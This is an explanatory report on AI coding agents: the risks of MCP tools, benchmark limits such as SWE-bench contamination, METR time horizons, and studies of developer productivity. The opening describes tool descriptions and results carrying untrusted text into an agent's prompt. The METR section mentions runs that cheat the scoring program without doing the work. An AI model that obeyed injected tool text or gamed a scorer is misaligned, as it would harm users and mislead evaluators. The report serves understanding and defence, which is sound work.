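An MCP server can put untrusted text into the prompt through its tool descriptions and through the results of tool calls. The descriptions let whoever runs the server influence the model before it calls any tool. The results can contain text written by other people, such as a message from an unknown customer in an issue tracker. PromptArmor recommends restricting plugins that bring in outside material such as email or web data.

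MCP tools can also do damage directly, for example by changing records in a database. A sandbox around the agent's shell commands doesn't limit what a server on another machine does with its own login. OpenAI therefore makes Codex ask for approval before calling any MCP tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only. The server supplies these marks, so the rule doesn't help if the server's developer left them out. In the earlier example, where a server gives the agent access to the database's logs, a login that can only read those logs would be a firmer limit.

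## How large a task can these tools finish?

In early 2026 the best coding agents had about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, provided the instructions were clear and a program could check the result. On work that OpenAI's researchers delegated in October 2026, agents had an even chance of completing tasks of roughly two hours.

### From single functions to weeks of work

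HumanEval, the 2021 test of Codex, consists of tasks that each require writing one function, which suits a completion model because there is nothing to look up. SWE-bench also requires finding the right code in a large repository and changing it without breaking the rest. In 2024, SWE-agent set a record on the full benchmark by solving 12.5% of the tasks. By February 2026, the best score on the cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, was 80.9%.

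SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks that span several files, and Rombaut notes that it is also meant to guard against models that have already seen the answers. Terminal-Bench tests general command-line work rather than project repair, and the best result on it in Fan and colleagues' experiments was 50.6%.

The largest tasks are whole programs. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help. Epoch believed this would take an engineer weeks, according to the post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Rewriting an existing program is a favourable case for an agent, because the original defines what the new one should do.

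### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had created 18 months earlier. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the small gain was due to the models or the tasks.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task in the code checker pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't request. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes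 one bug, but its tests cover three, because the developers had fixed all three in the same pull request. Another 5.1% had other serious flaws.

These flaws remained after the 2024 review and affect about 82 of the 500 tasks. An assistant that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could be expected to reach legitimately.

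GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more of this contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the real fix, and a separate check looked for cases where it had revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the new text-matching rule and the exact line numbers of the change. Because the method was designed to extract whatever a model remembered, it shows that the models had trained on some of the solutions but doesn't measure how much this raised their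 scores. OpenAI did find signs that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete fix. Claude Fable 5.2 still produced remembered fixes in Endor Labs' test, so the problem persists in newer models.

Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a harness with the same model. Fixes the model memorized in training should help both versions about equally, so the difference between their scores can be informative even when the scores themselves are unreliable.

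### Passing the tests and getting merged

A patch can also pass sound tests and still be unacceptable. For example, an agent might add `fetch_user` to `db.py` but leave the old `get_user` beside it with nearly the same code. The hidden test and all the others pass, but a maintainer would probably send the change back because the project now has two functions to keep consistent.

According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, citing code quality and broken project conventions. Maintainers also reject changes written by people, so not all of these rejections reflect problems specific to agents. Even so, a success rate based on tests overstates the share of tasks on which an agent could replace a finished human contribution.

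Part of the gap comes from weak tests rather than style, which is why Claude Opus 4.5 scored much lower on the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*. Overly detailed issue descriptions can also inflate scores. Rombaut cites a 2026 study by Garg and colleagues in which such descriptions raised agents' success rates, and few programmers write their requests that carefully.

### How much of a score belongs to the harness

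Rombaut chose not to benchmark the 13 harnesses because a score depends on the model, the prompt and settings such as the step limit, as well as the harness. Some earlier studies made its effect even harder to isolate by running a different model in each harness.

Thangarajah and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the harness. The table gives SWE-bench Verified success rates for two models that other developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for coding, and for the general model each one started from.

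| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Its starting model | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Its starting model | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |

The Nebius model learned from trajectories recorded in OpenHands and lost 29 points in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't parse its tool calls, so most runs contained no usable action. That score is almost useless for judging whether the model can fix bugs.

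Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning in one harness creates the gap, since the starting models' scores vary by fewer points. The case is weaker in relative terms, because SWE-Lego's starting model kept only 28% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, while the fine-tuned Nebius model kept 41%. Differences in set-up may also account for some of the drop, since the fine-tuned models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports, whereas the team ran the other three harnesses itself.

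The harness seems to matter less for the strongest models. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat* mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no significant difference from its earlier results. METR's estimates have such wide margins of error that only a large difference would have been significant. Bhola and colleagues also found no significant difference between SuperCoder and OpenCode when both ran Claude Opus 4.7. A programmer choosing a small open model should therefore check which harness its developers trained it in, while someone using a leading model can probably give more weight to price and convenience.

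### How METR measures the length of a task

A percentage on a benchmark doesn't tell a programmer how big a job to hand over. METR tries to answer that with the time horizon, which expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an estimate.
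2. The agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as a trick that satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

If *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and β = 1, the agent would have a 67% chance on a two-hour task and a 33% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be just one hour.

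The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

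METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), started the series below. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added o3. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
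| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the doubling time was under four months, though METR enlarged its set of tasks during that period.

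In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called such forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026).

### How precise the horizons are

The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test had too few tasks hard enough to show where the model would start to fail. Cotra reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

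METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The larger set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

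The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's testers were faster or slower than average by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only successful attempts, which makes a task that many people fail look shorter than it is. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

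Equal multiples of human time aren't equal increases in difficulty for a model, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks of 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch, so that stretch can't explain the growth in the table.

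On 20 November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added far longer tasks and some with no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

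### Work that people actually delegate

METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real jobs, and its results dropped substantially when people judged an agent's work as a whole instead of running tests on it. Figures from inside OpenAI give an idea of the difference. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks that staff had delegated, without anyone stepping in:

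| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers changed what they delegated over these months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Two points can't confirm that the curve fits, but they suggest that task length matters less in real work than in METR's tests, and that many short tasks fail for other reasons, such as missing background knowledge or an impossible request.

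The kind of work matters too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks worth a few days of a researcher's time. The same report found that more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene, as summarised in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Both statements can be true because an agent may be able to do a task without doing it reliably.

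Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes these figures as evidence against forecasts that extend METR's trend. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizon predicted from benchmarks is 33 times what OpenAI measured internally and 41 times what Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's numbers, the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

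The ratios are probably too large. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into horizons instead of using METR measurements of the models. METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently, because METR times people who are new to the project, while OpenAI counts the hours of its own researchers, who know the code. A job that takes an insider two hours could take a newcomer a day. Correcting for a difference of that size would still leave a wide gap, and the messiness of real work is the most likely reason for it.

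In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which is research that isn't limited to coding. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index.

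## Do coding agents make developers more productive than completion did?

Agents seem to increase programmers' code output much more than completion did, but the gain in finished software is far smaller. Direct comparisons are rare, and the first controlled one had only 20 participants. Most studies compare one kind of tool with no AI, or with whatever programmers were using before.

### Trials of completion

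The best-known figure for completion comes from a single task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The group with Copilot took 55.8% less time than the group without it. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), the trial took place in spring 2022 with 95 professional programmers, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many people finished.

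Later studies of completion found smaller gains. In a 2024 trial at Google, 96 engineers worked on a single, more complex task, and those with three AI features were about 21% faster, with a wide margin of error (*How much does AI impact development speed*, 2024).

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed the largest trials, which measured ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each firm gave a randomly chosen group of its developers early access to Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code. Across all 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks, counted as pull requests, by 26.08%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

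The firms designed and ran these experiments themselves, as MIT Sloan explains, and Microsoft owns GitHub. The experiments are still the strongest evidence that completion helped, because access was assigned at random. But the measure is the number of pull requests, not hours, so it can rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, wanted a test with realistic work and a fixed measure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) objected that writing an HTTP server is unlike most software work and that the code probably resembles code in the models' training data. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

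Developers listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. This produced 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

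The measure was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when developers could use AI (*S* = 0.19, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.39). The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' predictions, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and the estimate corrects for that.

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also consulted economists, who had predicted savings of 39%, and machine-learning experts, who had predicted 38%.

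In the recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and reviewing and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: over-optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. For example, someone who had worked on the `get_user` project for five years would know without searching that `jobs.py` calls the function and has no test. The researchers expected that AI might still speed people up in unfamiliar code or small new projects.

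Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. With only 16 developers, neither comparison is conclusive.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admitted to holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended work also stayed out because it was harder to describe as a study task, even though AI might have helped more there. The participant expected the result to be out of date within months because newer models needed much less guidance.

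The trial also can't show whether agents were better or worse than completion. On tasks where AI wasn't allowed, developers had to turn off completion based on language models too. They used Cursor's agent or chat on most of the tasks where AI was allowed, so the 19% is the combined effect of every AI tool they chose to use.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. In its February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers (95% interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (95% interval: a 15% cut to a 9% increase), but both intervals include zero.

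METR considered the data too unreliable to measure the effect, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

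An experiment can miss a large benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose an agent cuts the time for a third of a developer's tasks by 80% and doesn't speed up the others. If the developer submits only those other tasks, the experiment will find no effect.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long developers spent on a task, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

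*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates an overall speedup of about 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer. To explore how much the missing tasks and developers might matter, it also used assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, which gave a speedup of 20%.

Giving everyone the same tasks avoids part of the problem. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, which ran in July and August 2026, gave employees of a large Indian IT services firm one day each to attempt the same 14 tasks in an internal application whose source code had never been online. Hidden tests graded the results. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with no AI, Copilot with Claude Haiku, or Copilot with Haiku and two stronger Claude models. No group was limited to completion, so the trial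 can show what AI adds but not how much of that comes from agents.

### What happened when companies and projects adopted agents

Studies of whole organisations don't require anyone to give up AI, but they can't randomly choose who adopts an agent. Among them, a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago comes closest to measuring a switch from completion to agents. Schulz summarises it in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, on Cursor's website. Sarkar measured what happened in organisations that already used Cursor before it had an agent, once the agent became the default. Their merged pull requests rose 39% relative to the trend in organisations that didn't use Cursor.

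The average size of a merged pull request didn't change significantly, so splitting the same work into smaller pieces probably doesn't explain the rise. However, organisations that chose Cursor early may have been growing faster than the others for unrelated reasons, and Cursor's models may have improved over the same period.

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. They examined engineers who started using either tool in the first full week of January. Using 461 days of earlier data, they modeled how these engineers' output moved with that of colleagues who never used the tools, then estimated how many pull requests the engineers would have merged without the tools. The engineers merged 24.0% more than that estimate (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%).

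These engineers already had Copilot's completion, chat and agent mode in their editors, so the gain came on top of all three. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, which suggests that the method doesn't produce gains by itself. But early adopters chose to adopt, and something else may have changed for them in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their study.

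Compared with their own weeks without the tools, engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50.1% more in weeks when they used one on five or more. Some of the increase may reflect the work itself, since engineers may use agents most in weeks with many easy changes.

Results were different for open-source projects. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that had configuration files for Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 55.4% in the first month after adoption and 14.5% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

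The study compares Cursor with ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, when many programmers in both groups were probably already using completion or chat. It also can't show how long anyone kept using Cursor, because a configuration file shows only that somebody set it up. The projects produced more code in months when developers were still changing those files, so part of the decline probably came from developers who tried Cursor and stopped using it.

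At Microsoft, the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may be one reason. Another possible reason is that their study followed the same people throughout, whereas the average for a whole project falls as less enthusiastic users join. Volunteers on open-source projects can also drop a tool more easily than employees whose company encourages it.

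### Code quality and review

He and colleagues also ran SonarQube, a program that looks for likely problems in code, on every project. After projects adopted Cursor, SonarQube's warnings rose by 30% and the code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted longer than the gain in speed. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

Most of the extra warnings came from the projects having more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects that had grown at the same rate, so the agent's code seems to have been harder to follow as well as more plentiful. He and colleagues estimate that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added later by 64.5%. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's gain, so they also suspect that frustrated developers gave up on the tool. SonarQube's warnings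 can be false alarms, and its complexity score was designed for human programmers.

Sarkar's study found no significant change in how often organisations reverted merged pull requests, and a slight drop in bug fixes. This is compatible with the open-source results, because teams usually revert changes that break something but can leave working code that is hard to follow in place for years.

Concerns about code quality also predate agents. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories, found more duplication and churn (code that developers rewrite or delete soon after adding it) after Copilot arrived. GitClear compared earlier years with later ones, so other changes in software development over that time could have contributed.

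Most agent-written changes seem to get accepted. In a study by Watanabe and others, cited by He and colleagues, projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. But merging doesn't prove that anyone looked closely. In a preliminary sample of 230 merged agent pull requests from established repositories, Amplifying found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. Some developers may have checked the agent's work themselves before merging it.

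How much work agents create for reviewers is one of the least studied parts of the question. Becker and colleagues found little difference between the two conditions in how long developers spent on changes after review, but they didn't time the reviewers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted merged pull requests, so their 24% figure wouldn't reflect any extra time colleagues now spend checking each one.

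### A small trial with both tools

*Code with Me or for Me* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared Copilot with the agent OpenHands among 20 students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent. Each student used both tools in random order, with 40 minutes per tool, for two tasks of the same type. The types were fixing bugs and adding features in real repositories, and analysing data from the web. The researchers chose tasks that agents couldn't solve alone.

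Students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot (5 of 20 students) and 60% with the agent (12 of 20). Those who succeeded spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 27.9 minutes with the agent, including 12.5 minutes reading its output and writing instructions while the agent worked alone for the rest. The agent reduced students' effort but not the total time, though this comparison rests on only five successful Copilot runs.

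Much of the saving came from chores. One student needed about eight minutes to set up the right software environment with Copilot, while the agent did this without help. Students using Copilot also ran the code and brought any errors back to the chat themselves, steps that an agent's harness handles.

This trial doesn't quite compare agents with completion either, because in the Copilot half, students mostly pasted the task into the chat and hardly relied on completion to write the code. Three of the four researchers also had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

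Despite the agent's better results, most students wanted to keep using Copilot. They found the agent less tiring and felt it let them do things they otherwise couldn't, but 55% understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. One complained that the agent had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each.

### A large study of both generations

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used the same method to measure the effects of completion and agents, with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared programmers who started using Copilot in 2022, when it offered only completion, with similar programmers from a year earlier, and did the same for people who adopted interactive agents in 2025. Comparison groups from the previous year are less likely to include people who were using the same tools without the researchers knowing.

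The table shows the change in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "All interactive agents" includes Codex and the two agents listed separately.

| Measure | Copilot completion | All interactive agents | Copilot's agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228.2% | +741.3% | +470.9% | +981.2% |
| Commits | +35.9% | +109.1% | +42.7% | +199.2% |
| Pull requests | +11.0% | +65.5% | +21.4% | +145.5% |
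| Releases | +10.2% | +20.3% | +1.3% | +29.2% |

Interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as completion did. Agents that work unattended and submit their own pull requests raised commits by another 34% of a programmer's earlier output. The completion result is close to what Cui and colleagues found in their randomised trials, which makes the method more credible.

These are averages of individual percentages, so they give a lot of weight to people who previously wrote little code. If one programmer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. Agents were still ahead among the most active quarter of programmers, whose commits rose 62% with interactive agents and 21% with completion.

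Agents' advantage over completion depends heavily on the product. Copilot's agent raised commits by barely more than Copilot's completion had three years earlier, and the difference is within the margin of error. Its effect on releases was indistinguishable from zero. Claude Code accounts for much of the advantage, perhaps because its early users were unusually skilled. At Microsoft, however, engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. Differences between the people who chose each tool, or between the versions they used, are a likely reason for the conflicting rankings.

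People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from busy periods, and the same bias affected agents, most of the 109% increase for agents would remain.

A harder problem is that the models changed along with the tools. The effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, while the effect of completion stayed flat in 2022, when its model didn't change. So some of the agents' advantage must come from better models, which completion tools now have too. Neither this study nor the trial with students tested the completion tools of 2026.

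### Why more code doesn't mean as much more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as review. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

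Here θ is how much the stage depends on the previous one, and σ is how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort. The estimated σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ were 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Under these assumptions, an agent that writes code faster helps much less than one that also reduces the work of checking it.

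The pattern continues after release. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores and has changed little on the software site SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four.

### What programmers use now

According to the companies' own figures, agents had overtaken completion at Cursor by early 2026, while completion was still ahead at Copilot in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues cite research showing that weekly messages to Cursor's agent rose 44% after the model releases of late 2025.

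Independent evidence supports the same conclusion but is less complete. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which most developers used tools like Copilot and few used agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer in which Claude Code was the most popular AI developer tool by early 2026. Its respondents may be keener on new tools than most programmers. METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4% in February 2026. None of these figures measures how much of a programmer's work is done with completion and how much with an agent.

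There is little direct evidence about which tasks programmers still use completion for. Sarkar found that junior developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's completion feature, and senior developers from its agent. Schulz suggests that experienced people may be better at judging an agent's changes or at giving it well-defined tasks. Some students in Chen and colleagues' study preferred Copilot because reviewing small suggestions helped them understand the code, which is a reason to use completion for work that a programmer wants to learn from or control closely.

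Microsoft engineers who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days in the previous three months had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who hadn't used it in their editor. But among the engineers who tried the CLI, those who had used Copilot in their editor at all before had 12% to 15% lower odds of using the CLI on at least five of the first 14 days than those who hadn't, perhaps because they already had a tool they liked.
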